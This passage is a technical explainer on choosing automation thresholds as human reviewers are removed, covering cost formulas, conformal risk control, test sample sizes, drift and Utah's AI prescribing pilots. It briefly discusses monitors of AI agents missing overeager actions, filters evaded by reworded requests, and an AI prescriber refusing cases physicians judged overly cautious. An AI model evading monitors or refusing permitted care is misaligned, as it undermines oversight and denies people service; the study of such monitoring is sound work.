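| Error-free (100%, 0%) | 0.1% | 98% | 0.95 |
| As in the worked example (90%, 5%) | 0.4% | 32% | 0.81 |
| Yan's flag-review group (54%, 11%) | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.41 |
| Dismisses almost everything (13.6%, 3%) | 1.8% | 5.2% | 0.10 |

The upper threshold falls furthest. A reviewer who dismisses 10% of positives causes an average loss of 2 units for every positive referred, which is twice the harm of a wrongful action. Once a case has a 32% chance of being positive, acting is better than risking a wrong dismissal. Many organisations would hesitate to act against someone who is probably innocent. If the result seems absurd for a particular action, the organisation has probably set F too low or M too high and should revise them before it removes any reviewers.

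A rule that only chooses between the reviewer and the existing system can also go wrong. When Yu and colleagues simulated a reviewer who was wrong 30% of the time, their rule cost 1.563 a day even after they adjusted it for those errors, more than twice the 0.596 for the cost-based threshold with no reviewer. On days when it did not refer to the reviewer, the rule could only use the existing 50% threshold, which was also poor.

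### From full review to none

Organisations often remove people in stages, and each stage changes different costs. The table uses the worked example, with reviewer rates of 90% and 5%.

| Arrangement | What changes in the costs | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | The reader catches most of what the system misses, so a flag prevents only (1 − h1) × M | 32% |
| Flag review | Nobody sees unflagged cases, so a miss costs M in full; a false flag costs r + h0·F | 0.4% |
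| Review band | The highest-scoring cases skip the reviewer, so a false positive among them costs F in full | 0.4% to refer, 32% to act |
| Review after the action | Every false flag does harm, but the reviewer undoes part of it | 2.7% |
| Appeal only | Only the people who complain get a correction | 4.6% |
| No review | Both errors cost their full amount | 4.8% |

The right threshold falls and then rises as human involvement shrinks. It falls by a factor of about 80 when an organisation moves from full review to flag review, because the system becomes the only check on most cases. It rises again in later stages as more false flags lead to harm. An organisation that adjusts its threshold only once, at the start, will therefore have the wrong one for most of the process.

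The figure of 32% appears in both arrangements because each requires the system to decide whether to act on a case that the reviewer might dismiss or has already dismissed. The two formulas differ only by the cost of a review, which is very small here.

### Actions that someone can undo

The fourth and fifth rows of the table depend on how much of the harm a later correction removes. Let a be the chance that someone corrects a wrongful action, and ρ the share of the harm that the correction undoes. The expected loss from a wrongful action is then (1 − a) × F + a × (1 − ρ) × F, which simplifies to

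F(1 − aρ)

This replaces F in the standalone rule. If staff also check every action, each flag costs a further r. The threshold changes little unless both a and ρ are high, as these invented cases show.

| Correction | a | ρ | Effective F | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user sees a wrongly reverted file edit and restores it | 95% | 90% | 0.15 | 0.7% |
| Staff check every action the same day | 95% | 50% | 0.53 | 2.6% |
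| A wrongly declined card works again by evening | 100% | 10% | 0.90 | 4.3% |
| Three in 100 wrongly treated people appeal and win | 3% | 90% | 0.97 | 4.6% |

The 2.7% in the earlier table is the figure for the second case with the cost of the reviews included. The calculation assumes that staff never undo a correct action.

Appeals hardly lower F if few people use them, however fair the process is. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports that the company banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans. About 4% of appeals succeeded, but a is the share of *wrongful* bans that were corrected, and nobody outside the company knows how many bans were wrongful. If 1% of all bans were wrongful, a is about 14%. If 5% were, it is under 3%. Even if restoring an account undid all the harm of the ban, the threshold in the example would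 fall from 4.8% to only 4.1% in the first case and 4.6% in the second.

A high success rate has the same gap. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that online platforms in the European Union overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested with them.

The value of a can also change without anyone deciding to change it. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about ten times as many as in the second half of 2024. If a company's appeals staff do not grow as fast as its bans, either people wait longer, which lowers ρ, or fewer get a proper hearing, which lowers a.

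### Limits on errors instead of costs

Many organisations will not put a number on F and M, least of all when M is a missed cancer, but they can set limits on errors instead. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SA-ROC (Safety-Aware ROC). A hospital sets a minimum precision for the cases that software acts on and a minimum share of truly negative cases among those it clears. The method tries every score in the hospital's data as a cutoff. It finds the lowest one above which the precision target holds and the highest one below which the clearing target holds. Cases that score between these two cutoffs go to a person.

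Kim and colleagues applied the method to two FDA-cleared mammography programs, using 1,000 images, 400 of them from women with cancer. The first program was the better detector overall, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.928 against 0.882. But when the hospital's target was to clear no cancers, the first program could clear only 167 images, while the second could clear 290. A few cancers with very low scores can greatly reduce the number of images a program can clear without missing a cancer, yet hardly affect the area under the curve.

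Very strict targets are also unreliable because, as Kim and colleagues warn, thresholds near 100% depend on a handful of extreme scores. The 290 cleared images included no cancers, but the true cancer rate among such images could still be about 1%. The uncertainty is even larger because the cutoff was chosen to exclude every cancer in the sample.

As with the chest X-rays, a target for cleared cases means little without the base rate, which was 40% in this study. Such targets are also averages over everything the software clears, so they can hide the riskiest cases. In the worked example, requiring 99.5% of cleared cases to be negative allows the system to clear cases with up to a 6.5% chance of being positive, which is higher than the standalone threshold. The system would then miss 49 of the 100 positives. An organisation that prefers targets to costs should therefore check whether it would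 accept the risk for each case right at the boundary.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses a different rule, which caps the error among automated cases and automates as many cases as the cap allows. *MOBA* (2019) describes a rule that caps the share of cases sent to review. This rule requires F and M but not the price of a review.

### Conformal risk control

A threshold that met its target on past data may miss it on new cases by chance. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that adds a margin to allow for this. An organisation could use it to limit misses.

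1. Collect n positive cases that played no part in training the system. This is the calibration set.
2. Choose α, the highest acceptable miss rate.
3. For each possible threshold, count the misses, k, in the calibration set.
4. Use the highest threshold at which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than α.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next case as a miss. With 199 positives and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss up to nine of them. With fewer than 19 positives, no threshold passes the test even with no misses, so the method flags everything. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 positives, which few organisations have for a rare danger.

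The method guarantees that the expected miss rate on the next positive case is at most α. This is an average over the calibration sets the organisation might have drawn, so a particular threshold can do worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of each growth that it missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many of the splits exceeded 10%. The average also doesn't show the miss rate within subgroups, such as images from one make of machine.

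Limiting misses does not limit false positives. Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used a related method to set warning thresholds for several systems, including a driver alert system. When they gave the method a worse score, the miss rate stayed within its limit but the false positive rate rose. Extra false positives take up some of a reviewer's time, but in autonomous use they all become wrongful actions. In the worked example, a 5% limit on misses leads to about 3,580 wrongful actions in 10,000 cases and a total cost of about 3,680, three times that of the standalone threshold. Setting this limit implies that a miss is 360 times as bad as a wrongful action, even though 5% sounds reasonable.

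Conformal risk control cannot directly limit total cost, because it requires a loss that never rises as the system flags more cases, and total cost first falls and then rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the loss can exceed the limit by any amount. Their fix replaces each case's loss with its worst loss at any threshold that flags as many cases or more. This doesn't help with total cost, because the most lenient threshold flags every negative case, so every negative case would count as a false alarm whatever threshold is chosen. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extend the theory to losses that both rise and fall.

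The guarantee also requires future cases to resemble the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this condition as *exchangeability*, which means that the joint probability of the old and new cases doesn't depend on their order. If the mix of cases changes in a known way, an organisation can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the kinds of calibration case that have become more common.

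Removing a reviewer can break this assumption even if the cases stay the same. Under flag review, nearly all the positives on record scored above the old threshold, because nobody looked below it. A calibration set built from those records contains almost no misses at the old threshold, so the method will set the new threshold too high. People may also behave differently once the system acts alone, for example by rewording a refused request until it gets through, and reweighting old cases cannot correct for behavior that those cases don't include.

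### If no threshold qualifies

Sometimes no threshold meets an organisation's requirements. Suppose an organisation requires the system in the worked example to find 80% of positives and to be right in at least half of its actions. At a sensitivity of 80%, the system acts on 80 positives and about 1,220 negatives, so its precision is 6%. If the organisation raises the threshold until precision reaches 50%, the system finds only 18 of the 100 positives.

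Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, argues that organisations must set their acceptance limits before anyone examines the test results. Otherwise, they will tend to relax the limits to whatever level the system can meet.

A better detector can solve the problem. To meet both requirements here, the two bell curves would have to be about 3.2 standard deviations apart instead of 2. The detector should be judged on how well it does in the range where it will act alone. In *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2025) give an example of two classifiers with the same accuracy and the same area under the ROC curve. One gives its highest-scoring negative case a 70% probability of being positive, and the other gives its own 80%. If the system acts above 75%, only the second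 classifier wrongly acts on a negative case.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) shows that the choice of detector can greatly affect how many cases software can handle alone under fixed limits. Deng's method lets software approve or block payments only where random checks of past cases support it. On a set of online payments, with fraud limited to 2% of approved cases, the software could handle 84% of payments alone using one scoring model, but only 36% using a simpler one.

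The organisation can also choose a milder action. A precision of 6% means about 15 wrongful actions for every correct one. That would be intolerable for closing bank accounts, but it may be acceptable for a text message that asks the customer to confirm a payment. In 2020, YouTube made its removals milder by withholding strikes for most videos it removed without human review. A milder action usually prevents less harm, so the organisation has to restate M as well as F.

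Another option is to automate a narrower set of cases. In Deng's method, if no blocking threshold qualifies, automatic blocking is off for that period and staff decide those cases, while automatic approval can continue. In tests on two sets of card and online payments, the software never qualified to block anything. It qualified for both actions only on a set of blockchain transactions. On one day, it approved 2,777 of 3,267 online payments and left the other 490 to staff. A hospital could likewise let software clear ordinary mammograms and have radiologists read every tomosynthesis exam.

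If an organisation accepts no misses, it cannot automate clearing. As M grows, r/M shrinks towards zero, and the two-threshold rule refers every case that it does not act on. Kim and colleagues found the same when they gave their method a policy that allowed no missed cancers. The software stopped clearing images and left all of them to people except those most certain to show cancer.

The remaining choice is to keep the reviewer, at least until better evidence is available. Yu and colleagues' river forecasting system does this by referring a case to a reviewer, whatever its score, when conditions differ too much from the training data. At ten other river stations, where the forecasts were wrong between 34% and 83% of the time, it referred every day's forecast. With a reviewer who made no mistakes, this was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten. Yu and colleagues treat referring everything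 as a temporary measure, because it saves no work and the system needs local data before it can do more.

Keeping the reviewer helps only if the reviewer is good enough to meet the requirement. If neither the system nor the available reviewers can meet it, the organisation needs better reviewers or should not take the action.

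## Testing a threshold before and after the reviewer leaves

An organisation testing a new threshold usually starts with its own records, which may hold years of cases that people have already decided. Because those records come from assistive use, they are poor evidence of how the system will perform alone.

### What the records leave out

When reviewers check only the cases the system flags, every recorded positive is one the system flagged, so sensitivity calculated from the records is 100%, however many positives the system misses.

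This gap matters most when the threshold has to be lowered. The short-staffed team in the earlier example flagged only its top 200 cases, at a likelihood ratio of 10, and should move to 4.95 once it stops reviewing. Its reviewers have never seen the cases between those two values. A team that moves up from 0.39 to 4.95 has less of a problem, because its reviewers have already decided every case the system will stop flagging.

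Those decisions contain mistakes, though. At a threshold of 0.39, the good reviewer in the worked example confirms 84 real positives and 149 false flags, so 64% of the positives on record are wrong. If nothing later corrects them, the base rate calculated from the records is 2.3% instead of 1%. The reviewer in the earlier table who confirms almost everything would leave records in which the system appears to have a precision of 80%, when its true precision is 3%.

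Reviewers see the system's output before they decide, so high agreement can mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers go along with it. Lonkar recommends counting four outcomes separately: machine errors that the reviewer corrected, machine errors that the reviewer accepted, correct outputs that the reviewer changed needlessly, and cases that the reviewer could not settle. The accepted errors matter most here, but an organisation can count them only if it learns the correct answers independently of the review.

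When the reviewers leave, even these labels stop. Apart from appeals, which seldom reveal cases the system missed, the only new records are the system's own decisions, and training on those teaches it to repeat its mistakes.

### Getting labels that the system has not influenced

The safest start is a silent trial, in which the system scores every live case and logs what it would have done at the new threshold, while people work without seeing its output. Researchers tested Google's mammography software this way in London and caught its outdated threshold before it could affect anyone. A silent trial uses real cases at the real base rate, so it measures false positives well. It can't show how people will respond once the system acts, such as by rewording refused requests. And if staff look at only some of the cases, the trial, like the records, will lack human judgments on the rest.

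To close that gap, the organisation can draw a random sample that includes unflagged cases and have people label it. The labellers should not see the score or whether the system flagged the case, so the organisation has to give them flagged and unflagged cases mixed together.

When two labellers work separately, their lists can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds six errors, the other finds five, and three errors are on both lists. The second labeller found half of the first one's six, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. Since she found five, there are about ten in total. The two lists contain eight different errors, so both labellers missed about two. If they tend to miss the same errors, the true number is higher.

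The sample can include a larger share of cases from the score range where misses are likely. In the worked example, a system acting alone at a threshold of 4.95 leaves 42 positives among 9,586 unflagged cases, and 35 of them score between 0.39 and 4.95. Labelling 10% of the cases in that range and 1% of those below it takes about 335 labels per 10,000 cases and finds 3.6 positives on average, compared with 1.5 for a uniform sample of the same size. However, the resulting estimate is less stable, because each positive found below 0.39 counts as 100.

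With planted cases, a company doesn't have to search for rare positives. It can write 3,000 dangerous commands, feed them to its classifier and intercept any that the classifier allows. However, someone has to think of each danger in advance. The agent classifier that Anthropic tested missed real overeager actions about three times as often as synthetic data leaks, so a company that had run only the synthetic test would have overestimated the classifier. Planted cases also can't be used to estimate the base rate or precision.

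Random audits and planted cases should both continue after launch. The audits should include cases the system acted on as well as those it left alone.

### How many cases a test needs

If the true miss rate is m, a test with n positives has a (1 − m)^n chance of showing no misses. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n, so a test with no misses shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Lonkar makes the same point about financial documents, where the upper bound on the risk is above zero even after zero observed errors.

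| Miss rate to rule out | Positives needed if the system misses none | Positives needed if it misses one | Random cases to label for the first figure, at a base rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 300,000 |

Labeling 300,000 cases at a minute each would take 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. If only 1 case in 100,000 is positive, as in the earlier example of requests to an AI model, the same test would require 300 million labels. When positives are that rare, planted cases are the only practical way to measure misses.

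A good system can easily fail such a test. A system with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 3,000 positives. An organisation that wants to accept good systems as well as reject bad ones needs a larger test that allows a few misses.

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 overeager actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The earlier example put the chance of an undetected overeager action in a run of 500 at 8%, but it could be anywhere from 4% to 14%. Anthropic explains that the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label it. Estimating the miss rate to within three percentage points would take about 600 such actions. The 0.4% false positive rate comes from 10,000 ordinary actions, so the true rate is probably between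 0.3% and 0.5%. Because harmless actions are plentiful, an organisation will usually know its false positive rate much more precisely than its miss rate.

These calculations also assume that the cases are independent. Lonkar warns that statements from one account, or invoices from one supplier, may not be. If a test contains 3,000 positives, ten from each of 300 accounts, and the correlation between errors within an account is 0.2, the test is only as informative as one with 3,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 1,070, independent positives.

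### Utah's staged removal of physicians

Utah is testing how to remove reviewers gradually. In October 2026 it began a one-year pilot in which Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the app serves only adults, prescribes only topical treatments and excludes severe acne. Two earlier agreements let AI renew prescriptions. Doctronic's covers 191 common drugs, and Legion's covers psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants.

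The stages for Doctronic come from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), and those for Legion come from a fact sheet by the same department. The entries for Nolla come from Lund's *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (2026), which quotes the company's own post. The table's last two rows apply the 3/n rule to a serious harm that has not occurred by the end of each stage.

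| | Nolla (acne) | Doctronic (renewals) | Legion (psychiatric renewals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve before issue | 100 patients | 250 patients | 250 requests |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | up to 500 patients | next 1,000 patients | next 1,000 requests |
| Later checks | 10% sample each month | 5–10% sample each month | random sample each month |
| Pass mark for agreement with physicians | 95% | no figure | above 98%, then above 99% |
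| Harm rate still possible after the first stage | 3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Harm rate still possible after the second | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Nolla must also have had no serious adverse events, and it needs the state's written approval before each move. These conditions are good at stopping a poor system. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the app's prescriptions in the long run, the app has about a 6% chance of reaching 95% agreement on the first 100 patients. If the long-run rate is 93%, the chance is 29% on 100 patients but only 4% on 500.

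These samples are much less likely to reveal rare harms. If the app seriously harms one patient in 1,000, there is a 90% chance that the first 100 patients include no such case and a 61% chance that the first 500 include none. Doctronic's second stage is twice as large, but still has a 37% chance of including none. Acne creams seldom do serious harm, which is a good reason to start with them. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners and heart drugs, so the larger numbers in its agreement are appropriate, though still small for detecting rare, serious mistakes.

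The monthly sample adds little on this point. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one each month is seriously wrong. A 10% sample would include such a case about once in ten months. The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, leaving about nine months of the pilot, so there is a 41% chance that the sample never includes one. If moderate mistakes doubled from 2% to 4% of prescriptions, physicians would have to review about 400 prescriptions, or four months of samples, for an 80% chance of detecting the change. A physician also reviews every case involving an escalation or a side effect, which will catch harms that patients notice and report.

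Accounts of the pilots' stages conflict in ways that affect what the pilots can reveal. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician approving Nolla's first prescriptions, but the company promises independent reviews by two physicians, which would allow the estimate of overlooked errors described above. ASCO AI in Oncology also reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Doctronic's second phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. With 1,000 patients, a 10% check would cover 100 and could rule out only a harm rate above 3%.

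### What agreement with physicians measures

Doctronic's results from its first five months depend heavily on how the reviewers' judgments are counted. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

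The second figure is biased upwards because second physicians reviewed only the disagreements, so their review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. If they had also checked the other renewals and questioned one in 20, the figure would have been about 92%. Even the 91% may be too high, since the physicians could see what the AI had decided. If reviewers never objected to a correct renewal but noticed only half of the wrong ones, an agreement rate of 91% would mean that 18% of renewals were wrong. The state has started an independent review.

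An agreement rate also counts all disagreements equally. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update written about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic graded its disagreements by medical risk and found none above "minor-to-moderate". This breakdown is more useful than a percentage, but it too depends on the company's own grading.

One strength of Doctronic's pilot is that physicians also review the requests that the AI does not approve, so the data include both kinds of error. The physicians considered 31% of those refusals overly cautious. In every 1,000 requests, the AI refused about 87 patients it could have served and about 193 it was right to refuse. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would in effect move the threshold,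 and it would also let through some of the 193. The results from the first phase would then no longer apply to the system patients were using, so physicians would need to review new cases at the new setting before the company moved to the next phase.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for Doctronic's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician still reviewed every refill and that each phase must prove safe before the next begins. That answers the objection to the first phase but not to the third, when most renewals will be issued without a physician reading them. For Nolla, the department's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows state-approved auditors to receive patient data without names for "statistical validation".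 Blind labelling by these auditors would be better evidence than the agreement rates.

### When the threshold stays and everything else moves

A threshold that passes its tests can later become wrong even if no one changes it, a problem called *drift*. New equipment may shift all the scores, as happened between the Swiss mammography machines. New users may bring a different base rate. An updated AI agent's harmful actions may look more ordinary than its predecessor's. Thresholds preset by a supplier, like those in the Aberdeen breast-screening study, carry this risk from the first day because the supplier chose them using other data.

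The table applies three such changes to the worked example, with the system acting alone at 4.95. Each change is half a standard deviation.

| | Cases flagged, of 10,000 | Positives found, of 100 | Wrongful actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 414 | 58 | 356 | 1,197 |
| New equipment raises every score | 1,035 | 76 | 959 | 1,443 |
| New equipment lowers every score | 144 | 38 | 106 | 1,342 |
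| Positives come to resemble negatives | 394 | 38 | 356 | 1,592 |

A change of equipment is easy to detect without labels, because the number of flags more than doubles or falls by about two-thirds. Moving the threshold by the same half standard deviation restores the original results.

The change in the last row does the most damage and is very hard to notice. Nearly all flags come from negatives, which have not changed, so the number of flags falls by only 20, well within ordinary variation. Moving to the new best threshold, which is almost exactly where the old one was, lowers the total cost by only about 1, because the detector itself has become worse. Monitors of AI agents face this kind of drift, and so do misuse filters when people learn how to get past them.

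Planted cases would reveal the drop in detection, provided someone keeps them up to date. If the organisation plants 100 positives a month, the system should catch about 58 of them if it performs as it did in testing, and about 38 after the change. The organisation would have to label 10,000 cases to find 100 positives through random audits.

### When to bring people back

An organisation should decide what will bring the reviewers back before they leave, for the same reason that it should set acceptance limits before anyone sees the test results. In the worked example, reasonable triggers would be that

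- the system catches fewer than 48 of the month's 100 planted positives,
- the share of cases flagged, or the median score, leaves its normal range,
- someone changes the equipment, the system, the model it monitors or the group of people it serves,
- the system misses a case that causes serious harm.

The first trigger would detect the fall from 58% to 38% within a month about 97% of the time, and it would give a false alarm in about 2% of months. A trigger is also a detector with a threshold, so its false alarm rate matters too. A monthly check with a 5% false alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and managers who have recalled staff for nothing may ignore the next warning. The third trigger needs no statistics. Lonkar calls repeating the test after such a change "requalification".

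Restoring human review is harder than removing it. The next table starts from the worst case above, in which positives have come to resemble negatives. Practised reviewers have the same rates as before. For illustration, reviewers who are out of practice have the rates of Yan's flag-review group.

| Response | Threshold | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The system continues alone | 4.95 | 1,592 |
| Practised reviewers return, and the threshold stays | 4.95 | 1,338 |
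| Practised reviewers return, and the threshold goes back down | 0.39 | 706 |
| Reviewers return out of practice, and the threshold goes back down | 0.39 | 1,486 |

Reviewers who return to a system that still uses its standalone threshold can dismiss false flags, but they never see most of the positive cases, which go unflagged. The organisation also has to restore the flag-review threshold, and it then needs enough people for about 3,060 reviews per 10,000 cases. If those people have lost their skill, review at that threshold is barely better than no review.

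Audits are the least labour-intensive way to keep reviewers in practice. Labelling random samples mixed with planted positives gives them regular work, occasional real positives and, unlike ordinary review, feedback on what they missed. But the audit sample described earlier takes about 335 labels per 10,000 cases, so it supports only about a ninth of the staff needed to restore review fully. An organisation with a small audit team can therefore restore review only for the cases where it helps most, and must stop or soften the automatic action for the rest. Claude Code's auto mode follows a simple version of this rule when it stops after repeated blocks.

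Utah can modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot at any time. If the state cancelled it, patients would go back to asking a doctor for renewals. This works while the pilot is small, because clinics still handle nearly all renewals. If software came to handle most of them, clinics would have little reason to keep staff for the work, and the state could no longer count on them to take it back at short notice.
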